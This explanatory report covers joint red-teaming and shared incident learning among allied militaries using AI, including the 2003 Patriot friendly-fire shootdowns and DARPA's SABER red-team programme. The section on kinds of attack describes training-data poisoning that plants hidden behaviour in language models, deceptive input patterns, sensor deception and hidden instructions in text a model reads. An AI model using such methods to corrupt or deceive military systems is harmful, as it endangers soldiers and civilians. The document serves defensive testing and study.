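# Joint red-teaming and shared incident learning among allied militaries that use AI

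## What allied militaries need to learn from one another about AI

Joint red-teaming and shared incident learning are two ways for allied militaries to find and fix failures in their artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In joint red-teaming, people play an adversary and try to make a system or its users fail, and two or more nations share the planning, the attacks, the findings or all three. In shared incident learning, a nation whose system has gone wrong tells allies that run similar systems, so that they can change theirs before the same thing happens to them. Computer security and civil aviation have used similar methods for decades. Applying them to military AI across national borders is much newer, and a good deal of the writing on it consists of proposals.

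### The AI that allied forces use

Allied forces use roughly four kinds of AI. One is the decision-support system, which is software that recommends or ranks actions, targets or plans for a person to decide on. The most prominent allied example is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. NATO's version connects the command and control systems through which headquarters receive information and issue orders, and it can run AI models from different makers, including France's Mistral AI and America's Meta. According to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), the system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, and NATO's security accreditation board has cleared it for the alliance's classified network.

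Recognition software picks out objects or patterns in images, radar returns and other sensor data. On 27 November 2026, Poland's defence ministry signed a five-year contract, worth about $300 million, for a system that includes such software, Maven, under the name Saturn. Großwald's *Poland Signs a Five-Year Contract With Palantir for the Maven Smart System* (2026) explains that the system combines data from drones, satellites and radars, detects and classifies objects in it, and helps to designate targets. *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) describes the same purchase as support for decision-making. Both descriptions are right, because one product can recognise a vehicle and then use that result in a recommendation, which will be wrong if the recognition was wrong.

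In October 2026 the United States, Britain and Australia tested autonomous vessels, which steer themselves for some or all of a task, together with crewed ones off Southern California (Singsit, *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California*, 2026). A British firm, DAS Ltd, brought software that divides tasks among a fleet of underwater vehicles. The firm's lead consultant said that the vehicles can work together with less direction from a central command, which helps where communications are poor (Newsroom America, *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play*, 2026). Poor communications also mean that nobody may be watching when such a fleet makes a mistake.

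General-purpose language models, which produce text and computer code on request, have spread fastest. The Pentagon opened its GenAI.mil platform in December 2025, and 1.7 million of its roughly 3 million personnel have now used it, about half a million of them nearly every day. The platform offers Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok. Staff have also used it to build some 100,000 agents, programs in which a model carries out a multi-step task, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. Most of this work is routine. A person familiar with the uses, cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, pointed to unclassified paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. But a senior Pentagon official said at the conference Harper covered that the department would extend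 such models to its secret and top-secret networks, where a wrong answer could do more damage.

### Words for failure, and for looking for it

Warner and Romansky (2026), in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, argue that armed services, agencies and nations need a common way to talk about military AI. Allies that share incident reports need common definitions because two countries that count different things as failures cannot pool their counts.

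An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, leaves its approved limits, fails badly at its task, or could foreseeably have caused serious harm. Suppose recognition software labels a civilian lorry as a missile launcher. If a crew fires on the lorry, the event is an incident with harm. If an operator looks at the video again and holds fire, it is a near miss, because it could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are worth collecting because they reveal the same weakness with less harm, and the people involved can still explain what they saw. A vulnerability is a weakness that could cause failure or that an enemy could exploit, whether or not it has led to an incident yet.

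Whether the lorry survives also depends on human–machine teaming, which is the division of tasks, information and authority between operators and an AI system. This includes who sees the raw video, how many seconds they have, and whether a junior operator may overrule the label. NATO's research arm, the Science and Technology Organization, published a study of such teaming in January 2026. The study examined how to balance human decisions against growing autonomy in machines, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*.

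Red-teaming is a structured exercise in which people play an adversary and try to make a system or its users fail, so that the weaknesses they find can be fixed. Against the lorry-spotting software, a red team might alter the look of vehicles or feed in false sensor data. Against a language model, it might hide misleading instructions in a document that the model will read. A red team might also target the operators instead of the software, swamping them with alerts until they stop checking.

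Militaries also use AI to play the enemy, which differs from red-teaming an AI system despite the similar name. The Joint Warfare Centre reported that in NATO's exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, Maven automated parts of the exercise script and the responses of the opposing forces. The AI was used there to help test the headquarters staff. The wargaming experiment with AI that a NATO team ran at Oxford Brookes University in November 2026, which Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* describes as the alliance's first of its kind, should not be assumed to be red-teaming of AI either. Such exercises may well reveal faults in the AI by accident, but an exercise counts as red-teaming of an AI system only if it includes people who set out to make that system or its users fail.

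Incident learning starts with reporting an event, but it also requires finding the causes, telling others who are exposed to the same problem, changing the system and checking that the change worked.

### The allied groupings

NATO, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, is one of four groupings that recur in this subject. It has 32 member states. It adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which defence ministers established in 2022, helps members apply NATO's six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation.

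AUKUS is a partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its first pillar covers nuclear-powered submarines, and its second covers advanced technology, including AI and autonomy. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute concluded in *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026) that the partners have built important mechanisms for cooperation and experimentation under the second pillar, but must still show that these produce results.

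The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP) is an older arrangement through which defence scientists from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) share research. The AI Partnership for Defense is a discussion forum that the Pentagon's AI office started in September 2020. In 2021 Defense News named twelve partner countries, including Finland, Israel, Japan and South Korea, so the forum reached well beyond NATO. Its members compared their experiences with data, training and institutional resistance and reviewed case studies for lessons, but they did not develop systems together.

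NATO and AUKUS were clearly working on AI in late 2026. It is harder to tell from outside how active TTCP and the partnership now are on AI.

### Why one ally's failure concerns another

The simplest reason for allies to learn from one another about AI is that they buy the same products. Palantir supplies Maven to the Pentagon, to NATO and now to Poland. *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, by Rozouvan, reports that a representative of NATO's military headquarters said in 2025 that nine member nations were already using it. Such products are built on general-purpose models from a handful of companies, mostly American. The International Centre for Defence and Security (2026), an Estonian think tank, sees this American dominance as a problem and thinks European allies need to be able to use advanced military AI without the United States. If an enemy discovers a weakness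 in a shared model or shared code while attacking one army, it can try the same attack on another, so the other armies need a warning from the one that was hit first.

Allied governments can sometimes rely on a supplier instead of warning each other, because a company that learns of a flaw can repair it for every customer at once. But the supplier has to hear about the failure, and customers have good reasons to limit its access. Poland's defence minister has promised that all keys, servers and information in Saturn will stay in the exclusive possession of the Polish armed forces, Großwald reports. That protects Polish sovereignty, but it also suggests that the evidence of a failure would stay in Poland until a Polish official decided to share it. Some failures also have little to do with the product. They come from the way a country trains its operators or writes its rules of use, and an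 ally with the same habits but a different supplier would learn more from them than Palantir would.

The argument from common suppliers also has limits, because two armies with the same software may run different versions of it on different data with different settings. A fault in one army's system may therefore be absent from the other's. A useful warning has to specify whether the fault lay in the model, the local data, the connection to other systems or the operators' procedures, not just report that Maven made an error.

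Failures also spread through data links. NATO says its data strategy moves users from isolated stores of data towards shared ones, and Maven exists largely to connect systems that used to be separate. An officer may then act on a label from another country's software without knowing which model produced it or how well it was tested.

Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026) quotes at length from a speech given in Colorado on 4 May 2026 by Major General Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine who is NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence. Lynch imagined two member states, each with a national AI model trained on its own imagery, with its own labelling conventions and priorities. Each sends an intelligence report to the same NATO commander, and the reports contradict each other. The commander then has to decide which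 report to use and how much confidence to place in it.

Lynch presented this case as hypothetical, but it could happen. Suppose analysts in one country label every tracked vehicle as a tank, while analysts in the other use that label only when they can see a gun. Models trained on those two sets of labels can disagree about the same photograph even if neither is malfunctioning. A confidence score may not settle the disagreement. A score of 90 per cent is informative only if somebody has checked how often the model is right when it gives that score on similar pictures.

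Lynch asked for agreed standards on how nations train and document their models, how they attribute AI products, and how much confidence each use requires. *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (Wentling, 2026) reports that he called for one common AI model. In the direct quotation in Breaking Defense, which is probably the better guide, he calls for common model *documentation* and common interfaces. A single model for all 32 members would remove contradictions between national models, but it would also give every member the same blind spots. When two models disagree, the commander at least knows that something needs checking.

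When allies fight in the same battlespace, one ally's error can kill another's people, as errors by US Patriot missile batteries did in 2003. Allies may also disagree about what counts as an error. *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) considers two allies that operate the same automated kill chain, the sequence from detecting a target to striking it, but have different national thresholds for permitting lethal action. Oktenli argues that NATO has largely succeeded in making the machines work together but has not settled whose threshold applies. Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the allies field the system. Without something like that, the same engagement could be an AI incident for one country, because the system left its approved limits, and an ordinary success for the other.

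Political differences may widen these gaps. According to the International Centre for Defence and Security, European governments assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would follow principles both sides had agreed on. It finds that Washington now prioritizes speed, while Europeans put more weight on safety, transparency and accountability. Allies with different priorities may disagree about which failures should be reported.

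### Test, report, share, revise

Learning from failure is a cycle of four steps. Allies *test* a system by attacking it under controlled conditions. They *report* what goes wrong, in tests and in service, and investigate the causes. They *share* the findings with others exposed to the same problems. Then they *revise* the system, the training or the rules of use, and test again to see whether the change worked and whether it broke anything else.

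Parts of each step already exist. NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups had a network of 182 test centres in 28 countries by March 2024, according to NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption*. Allied cyber exercises such as Crossed Swords 2026 let attackers practise, but neither these exercises nor the test centres amount to joint red-teaming of AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed the existing channels for military AI cooperation and found that joint testing and evaluation was important but under-represented. Where militaries report AI incidents at all, they mostly do so nationally, and a proposed US reporting programme would also be national.

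Secrecy makes it harder for allies to share what they learn about AI. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's head of cyber and digital transformation, said in November 2026 that "the bottleneck is often not technology, but permission", meaning classification, national rules and decisions about trust. Gulf News' *Who controls the battlefield as AI transforms modern warfare?* quoted him on the adoption of AI in general, but his point applies with more force to failures, because a precise account of how a system fails would also show an adversary how to defeat it.

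SpaceWatch.Global's *Space Café Radio* (2026) summarises General Lynch's view that military lessons are easier to spot than to turn into capability, doctrine and policy.

Public accounts of these groupings do not describe a standing allied system that joins the four steps. NATO expects more standards, assessment templates and review processes under its revised strategy, and these could become parts of such a system. The review board is the closest fit to run it, as the focal point for responsible development and use of AI. But no body on the public list of those that support innovation at NATO, including the board, has the stated task of collecting reports of AI failures and passing them to the members at risk. Some arrangement may exist in secret, or informally between two or three close partners. That would help the countries inside it, but other users of the same software would still have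 nowhere obvious to send a warning.

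## The Patriot shootdowns of allied aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in eleven days. Late on 22 March, a Patriot destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, and on 2 April another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. All three airmen aboard the two aircraft died. American and British investigators published at least summaries of their findings, so readers can trace the failures from what the operators saw on their screens to the changes made years later.

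Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. A battery has a radar, a control station for the operators and several launchers. According to CSIS's *Patriot*, a reference page from a Washington think tank, 18 countries operate the system.

The Patriot system used in 2003 was automated but did not use machine learning. Engineers had written criteria for each kind of threat, and the computer compared radar tracks with them. Investigators could therefore read the criteria and judge whether they were too broad. A classifier trained on data has no such list, so people have to test it to work out what it responds to. Much of what else went wrong could also happen with newer systems. The software mislabeled the aircraft, and the operators had little time, little other information, and had been trained to trust the software. *Incident 445* in the public AI Incident Database covers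 the F/A-18 shootdown, though the entry wrongly assigns the Army's battery to the Navy.

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the history of the automatic mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. One of the manufacturer's engineers told him that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistaken identity is more likely. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War because people could not react fast enough to direct each step of engaging a ballistic missile.

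### The Tornado engagement

The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a six-page summary of the RAF board of inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair flying back from a mission over Iraq. Before take-off, ground crew had tested its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio signal with a coded reply, and found it working. On the way home the aircrew confirmed that the IFF switches were set correctly. At just under 18,000 feet the pilot began to descend towards Ali Al Salem air base.

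A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the Tornado. The aircraft's descending flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery itself. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. Patriot treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so a fault in a friendly aircraft's IFF equipment counted as evidence that it was an enemy weapon. The operators' screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

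The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, but its rules of engagement allowed a crew to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence. The crew fired, and their missile killed both British airmen before either had begun to eject. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed.

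It is less clear how far the launch was a human decision. The board wrote that the crew launched the missile, but Hawley describes batteries that "remain" in automatic mode after the incident, which suggests that this one was too, and that the crew's real choice was whether to stop the shot.

### What the investigators found

The RAF board named eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria. Engineers had based these on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the board thought they should have been much narrower and fitted to those Iraq was known to have. It also faulted the rules of engagement for giving too little protection to friendly aircraft that were wrongly labelled.

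The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The operators had practised recognising generic threats but had not concentrated on spotting false alarms. (Later experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence, bear on this point.)

The battery also lacked the wider air picture. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could contact its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had a fuller picture.

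Identification failed on both sides. The battery could send the encrypted signal, Mode 4, but there is no firm evidence that the Tornado responded to any such signal at any point in the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery. Those codes might have given the battery another way to identify the Tornado, although a power failure could have prevented that reply too.

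The remaining factors concerned planning. The people who wrote the return procedures had not allowed for the Patriots' locations. The instructions on flying without IFF were misleading, and the procedure for IFF failure could help only crews that knew their IFF had failed.

A joint red team could have looked for most of this before the war by flying a friendly aircraft along the published route with its IFF off and checking which symbol appeared on the battery's screen.

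A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance across the whole war and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. On the shootdowns, the task force found three shortfalls. Mode 4 "performed very poorly", air defence systems did not share enough information to give crews a common picture, and Patriot's largely automatic operation did not suit that war.

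According to the board's figures, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, roughly 4,000 for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. Patriot wrongly shot down two coalition aircraft, about one in 20,000 flights, but because it engaged only eleven targets, those two errors were 18 per cent of its engagements, as Hawley calculated. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, software can be right about almost every track and still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it fires. The same is true of any recognition software that looks for rare targets.

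The task force said the trouble with Mode 4 was "not exactly a surprise", because it had shown up in many training exercises. The task force was puzzled that nobody had ever had the resolve to fix it.

### Where the accounts differ

US Central Command, which ran the war, released its findings on the Tornado on 14 May 2004, the same day as the British. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the command attributed the misidentification to a failure in the aircraft's transponder, the radio that sends the IFF reply. The command also found that the Patriot crew had followed its procedures and had not been negligent. Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause.

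Both countries found that the transponder had failed and that the Patriot crew had obeyed its rules. The RAF board also counted those rules, the software criteria and the training among the causes, which the American announcement did not. An air force with only the American version would have checked its transponders, while the British version would also have given a Patriot operator reason to narrow the classification criteria. America's own Defense Science Board criticised the training and the automation too, so the split was not simply between the two countries. The press service was also summarising a news release, and the full American report may have gone further.

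The British and American investigations ran in parallel and shared information openly. The RAF board had American witness statements and praised the US Army's help. Two of its recommendations were close to the last steps of the learning cycle: that the American investigators receive its full report, and that British liaison officers at Central Command follow up on what the Americans did about their own.

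### The F/A-18 and the limits of a quick warning

American commanders acted before the inquiries were finished. Hawley writes that after the Tornado was shot down, they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status, which was meant to give people a chance to check again before firing.

The F/A-18 shootdown happened under this new rule. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

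Central Command gave a different account. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported from Central Command's summary that one battery mistook the aircraft itself for a missile and told the command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later another battery made the same mistake. Each report made the operators more confident in the others, and the centre ordered two missiles launched. The summary did not explain what had fooled them. Hawley offers an explanation, but he was writing 14 years later and partly from memory, and the public record does not establish whether anyone meant to fire. He also recalls that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, whereas Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both could be true if commanders rejected the recommendation.

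On either account, agreement among operators was weaker confirmation of a target than it seemed. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, an executive at Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, says that two soldiers in each battery see exactly the same display and work together to confirm targets. Two people with identical displays can catch each other's misreadings but cannot easily catch an error in what both displays show.

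Faster sharing after the Tornado shootdown probably would not have saved the F/A-18. The same army shot down both aircraft, and it had already changed its procedure before the second shootdown. Pilots also knew of the danger. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, who died in the F/A-18, had named avoiding American Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home. The specific findings about the Tornado would not have helped much either, because they concerned a broken transponder and the criteria for anti-radiation missiles, while the F/A-18 shootdown involved a supposed ballistic missile.

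Rehearsing the standby rule might have helped more. If a crew had practised the new procedure against a false track, somebody could have noticed that an order to get ready was in effect an order to fire.

Earlier warnings had gone unheeded. Hawley cites reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991, and a paper he wrote in 1992 on the hazards of automated air defence. An officer on the investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. The Army also had *Research Directions for Humans In Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994), which was written for its own research institute. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, and they did not fire again in that war. This weakened the defence, because a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly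 for anyone to ask permission. The coalition was lucky that no more missiles came.

Four other coalition nations had 22 Patriot fire units between them in the war, and these were exposed to the same risk as the American batteries. It is unclear from the published summaries what the Americans told those nations' crews between the two shootdowns.

### What changed, and how slowly

The British inquiry took twelve months, and the ministry needed two more to publish. The Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* gives two reasons for the delay. The board was waiting for a study of the Tornado's IFF by the defence research company QinetiQ, and it had trouble getting American technical data in a format that British systems could read. The format problem delayed the inquiry even though the two countries were close allies and were cooperating well. The American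 summary on the F/A-18 took more than 20 months. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified.

| Problem | What followed |
|---|---|
| Tornado IFF could fail without warning | The RAF's reviewing commander called for a cockpit warning in every failure mode and an IFF check after each take-off. The ministry said in 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way, but gave no completion date. |
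| Mode 4 unreliable | The Defense Science Board told the Pentagon to find and fix the fault. Its summary sets no deadline. |
| Too much automation | The Defense Science Board asked for more operator control, through new software, displays and training. By 2017, Hawley reports, the Army had added oversight of firing decisions. |
| Crews trained to trust the system | The Army added cases like those of 2003 and taught crews to question a classification. Hawley found that it had not substantially lengthened training. |
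| Patriot's authority to fire | The Air Force withdrew it after the F/A-18. The restriction was still in place in 2017. |

The Army identified part of the training problem within months. In July 2003, Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* quoted a briefing which conceded that operators' skills at tracking other air traffic had declined during 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles. The Army Research Laboratory began an assessment in 2004, and Hawley (2008), in *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment*, describes three years of work implementing and evaluating some of the fixes.

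Hawley was still dissatisfied in 2017. The Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, which he considered perhaps the most important change. But it still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient, and in tests of software upgrades crews still made errors like those of 2003, particularly when events did not go as expected. His assessment calls for some caution because the Army had ignored his advice, but he had also led much of the follow-up work.

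The Pentagon had planned to build the lessons into MEADS, a successor that American and European firms were developing together, and expected the move from Patriot to be complete by about 2015. Patriot is still the Army's main system, so deferring lessons to a successor may delay them for a long time.

### Friendly fire between allies in 2026

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US Air Force F-15E fighters over Kuwait during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

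It is not clear who fired. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report in which an unnamed US official said that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles at the American jets. People familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected a Kuwaiti F/A-18, but Janes, the defence publisher, said the claim that a single fighter shot down all three was uncorroborated. The case has less in common with the Tornado shootdown if a pilot fired than if a ground battery did. Neither CENTCOM nor these reports attribute the shootdown to AI. CENTCOM appears to have published no findings by early December, nine months after the shootdown, though the Tornado inquiry took longer than that.

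Two other recent cases involved only American forces. In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down one of the Navy's own F/A-18s over the Red Sea, and the Navy has released a summary of its findings. On 4 December 2026, a US F-16 was lost near the Strait of Hormuz after what CENTCOM called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). The investigation of that loss has only begun.

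## How a joint red-team exercise on a military AI system works

One of the most detailed public plans for red-teaming military AI comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon. In March 2025, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) invited bids from organisations that could help attack a self-driving ground vehicle, and later a set of drones, in battlefield-like conditions. Allies running a joint exercise would follow much the same steps as this American programme, but at each step several governments would have to agree on matters that DARPA can settle alone.

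### Choosing the system, the mission and the enemy

The organisers first choose a system and a mission for it to carry out. The mission determines what counts as a failure, so the red team can tell which of a model's strange outputs would matter to a soldier. In SABER's first exercise, a ground vehicle drives itself to a destination while the red team tries to slow it down. In the second, drones fly missions such as reconnaissance or strike, and the red team tries to lower their success rate.

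The system includes much more than the model. An enemy could also interfere with its surroundings, its sensors, its data links or the pipeline that supplies training data. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, says that thinking about these risks has been "overly focused on the model".

Allies also have to choose which version of a product to test, because they may run different versions on different data. A demonstration copy is probably the easiest to share, but the findings may not apply to any system in service. They could instead test one country's working installation, and the others could then check whether the findings apply at home. The country that goes first would be making a large concession, since it would show its allies its weaknesses without seeing theirs.

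The organisers then write a threat model, which sets out the adversary's goals, knowledge and resources. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) says that AI red teams often neglect this step. It cites criticism that research on tricking chatbots into producing forbidden material sometimes targets material anyone could find with a web search. For a military drone, the enemy might be an infantry unit with paint and printed patterns, or a state that has captured the same type of drone and taken it apart. A red team imitating the infantry unit should not start with a copy of the drone's software.

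Allies know different things about their adversaries and cannot always tell one another how they know. A threat model that every participant is allowed to read could therefore describe a weaker enemy than the best-informed ally expects. That ally could partly solve this by telling the red team which abilities to assume the enemy has, without revealing the intelligence behind them.

### The main kinds of attack

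An attacker can corrupt a model's training data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite research at the AI company Anthropic which found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant hidden behaviour in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Collecting more training data therefore does not necessarily make the attack less effective. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that an attacker could use the same approach to make an autonomous weapon avoid any target with a particular mark.

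Attackers use deceptive inputs against a model that has already been trained. A pattern on the roof of a lorry, for example, might cause recognition software to misidentify the vehicle. DARPA points out that researchers have mostly demonstrated such attacks in controlled settings and often with full access to the model. On a battlefield, the pattern also has to work despite glare, weather and the angle of the camera.

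Sensor deception happens earlier in the chain, when an attacker interferes with a camera, radar or navigation signal so that the model receives false data. Attackers can also hide hostile instructions in text that a language model will read, or pressure the operators with floods of alerts or false urgency.

According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), SABER covers corrupted data, deceptive inputs and sensor deception. It excludes language models but includes the effect on a human supervising the machine.

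### ATLAS and the NATO exploratory team

Teams from different countries need common names for attacks, or they will argue over whether two reports describe the same weakness. The obvious source of names is ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. MITRE took the idea from ATT&CK, its older catalogue of cyber attacks. ATLAS distinguishes tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, from techniques, which are the ways of achieving them. Teams can then describe a whole attack as a sequence of named steps.

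DefenseScoop's *NATO taps MITRE to lead AI adoption and assurance ‘exploratory teams’* gives an example from Christina Liaghati, who was leading MITRE's work on this. Two people exploited a weakness in how Shanghai's tax authority used facial recognition and took $77 million over two and a half years. Many armies use recognition software to identify who or what is in front of a camera, and they can use the catalogue to see which steps of the fraud would also work against them.

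With common names for attacks, a Dutch team could report that it reached a model through a supplier's network and then altered the training data. A Canadian team could check whether it had found the same route before either country released details of the system. *Adversarial machine learning*, written by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a complementary scheme. It sorts attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, which helps in writing a threat model. But no catalogue lists attacks that nobody has thought of yet, so if every allied team works only through the ATLAS entries, they will all miss the same attacks.

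NATO took up ATLAS in 2023. NATO's Science and Technology Organization can set up an exploratory team, a one-year research group, if at least two member nations support it. More than ten countries and NATO bodies backed two such teams on AI, according to Trifiletti's *NATO Leverages MITRE's AI Expertise*. One dealt with adopting AI. Liaghati and her MITRE colleague Keith Manville led the other, which dealt with the security of AI systems that coalitions use. Its aims included developing red-teaming capabilities and exercises.

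The security team adapted past attacks on companies and governments to the ways NATO uses AI, so that members could see concrete cases close to their own. A need also emerged early in the work for a protected way to share threat intelligence. Liaghati told DefenseScoop that executives at Microsoft and Google had described being unable to call a friend at a rival company to warn of a flaw that probably affected both. The team's known contribution is the vocabulary and the adapted cases, since neither account describes the team attacking a system.

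Exploratory teams can grow into research task groups, which run for three years. It is not clear from public sources whether this one did, but the research has continued in some form. The NATO S&T Journal's call for papers for a special issue, planned for autumn 2026, refers to a NATO symposium on AI security and assurance for military systems in McLean, Virginia, in October 2025. One of the issue's guest editors, Diane Kotras, had co-led the exploratory team on adoption.

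### Rules, access and people

Before the exercise starts, the system's owner and the red team agree on rules of engagement, which cover what parts of the system the team may attack, what it must leave alone, who can stop the exercise and what happens to the findings. Under DARPA's rules, the SABER team may break into the vehicle's computers to corrupt the inputs its AI receives, so that the AI steers badly, but may not take over the steering itself, because that would reveal nothing about the AI.

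That restriction suits a research programme, but it would be a poor rule for an army deciding whether to send the vehicle to war. Sinha and colleagues argue that real attackers look for the weakest part of a system, whether or not it involves AI. Allies could sensibly compromise by running some trials under DARPA's restriction, to learn about the AI, and others without it, to learn about the vehicle.

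The rules for a joint exercise must also satisfy several legal systems and at least one supplier. Sinha and colleagues note that the usage policies of leading AI providers often don't protect people who test their models in good faith. An allied team attacking Maven, for example, might need permission from the country that runs the installation, from Palantir, and from the maker of the system's language model. If the organisers seek these permissions late, the team will probably test only what nobody objects to.

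The rules also set how much the red team can see. DARPA plans to try four levels of access in SABER. With white-box access, the team can inspect the model's inner workings, and with grey-box access it has part of that information. With black-box access, it sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Hidden-box access appears to mean that it cannot see even those.

A red team's level of access changes what its results mean. A successful attack with full access proves that a weakness exists, but not that an enemy could reach it. If a team that sees only the system's outputs fails, it may simply have run out of time. In an allied exercise, the system's owner will be tempted to give its own citizens full access and its allies only the outputs. If the owner's team then breaks the system and the allied team does not, the difference may have nothing to do with skill, so every finding should be recorded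 with the level of access the team had.

SABER's staffing rules show how much a national exercise differs from a joint one. Lead contractors must be US organisations, and anyone at the experiments needs a US clearance at SECRET level or above. When a prospective bidder asked about using a crowd of testers in different places, DARPA replied that this would be hard because the work would happen on site.

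Teams drawn from several forces should find more flaws, because their members know different languages, tactics and equipment. How to organise these teams is less clear. *Organization Matters*, a 2025 study of red-teaming generative AI in companies and other organisations, notes that researchers have not fully examined how subject experts, automated tools, red teamers and users work together. Mixing nationalities would make that coordination harder.

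### Running the exercise and scoring the attacks

DARPA wants the SABER team to gain access to the target without help, so the team gets no passwords, ready-made back doors or advance copy of the model. The target comes with its own equipment for retraining, so the attackers can try to poison the data during the exercise and see whether the next version of the model is worse. Each exercise consists of four one-week experiments over nine months. The team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, to establish a baseline, and brings new ones to the other three.

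Allies would also want to test the links between national systems, since one country's wrong label may reach another country's commander. Organisers are likely to drop these links first, because connecting two classified networks for a test takes time and permission. If they simulate the links instead, they will learn about each system separately but little about the coalition. Operators who know they are in an attack exercise will also be more suspicious than a tired crew on an ordinary night. Mixing in many uneventful trials should help.

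DARPA scores the SABER attackers with a formula it calls ARTE, for AI Red Team Effectiveness:

ARTE = 1 / (θ<sub>P</sub>P + θ<sub>T</sub>T + θ<sub>C</sub>C)

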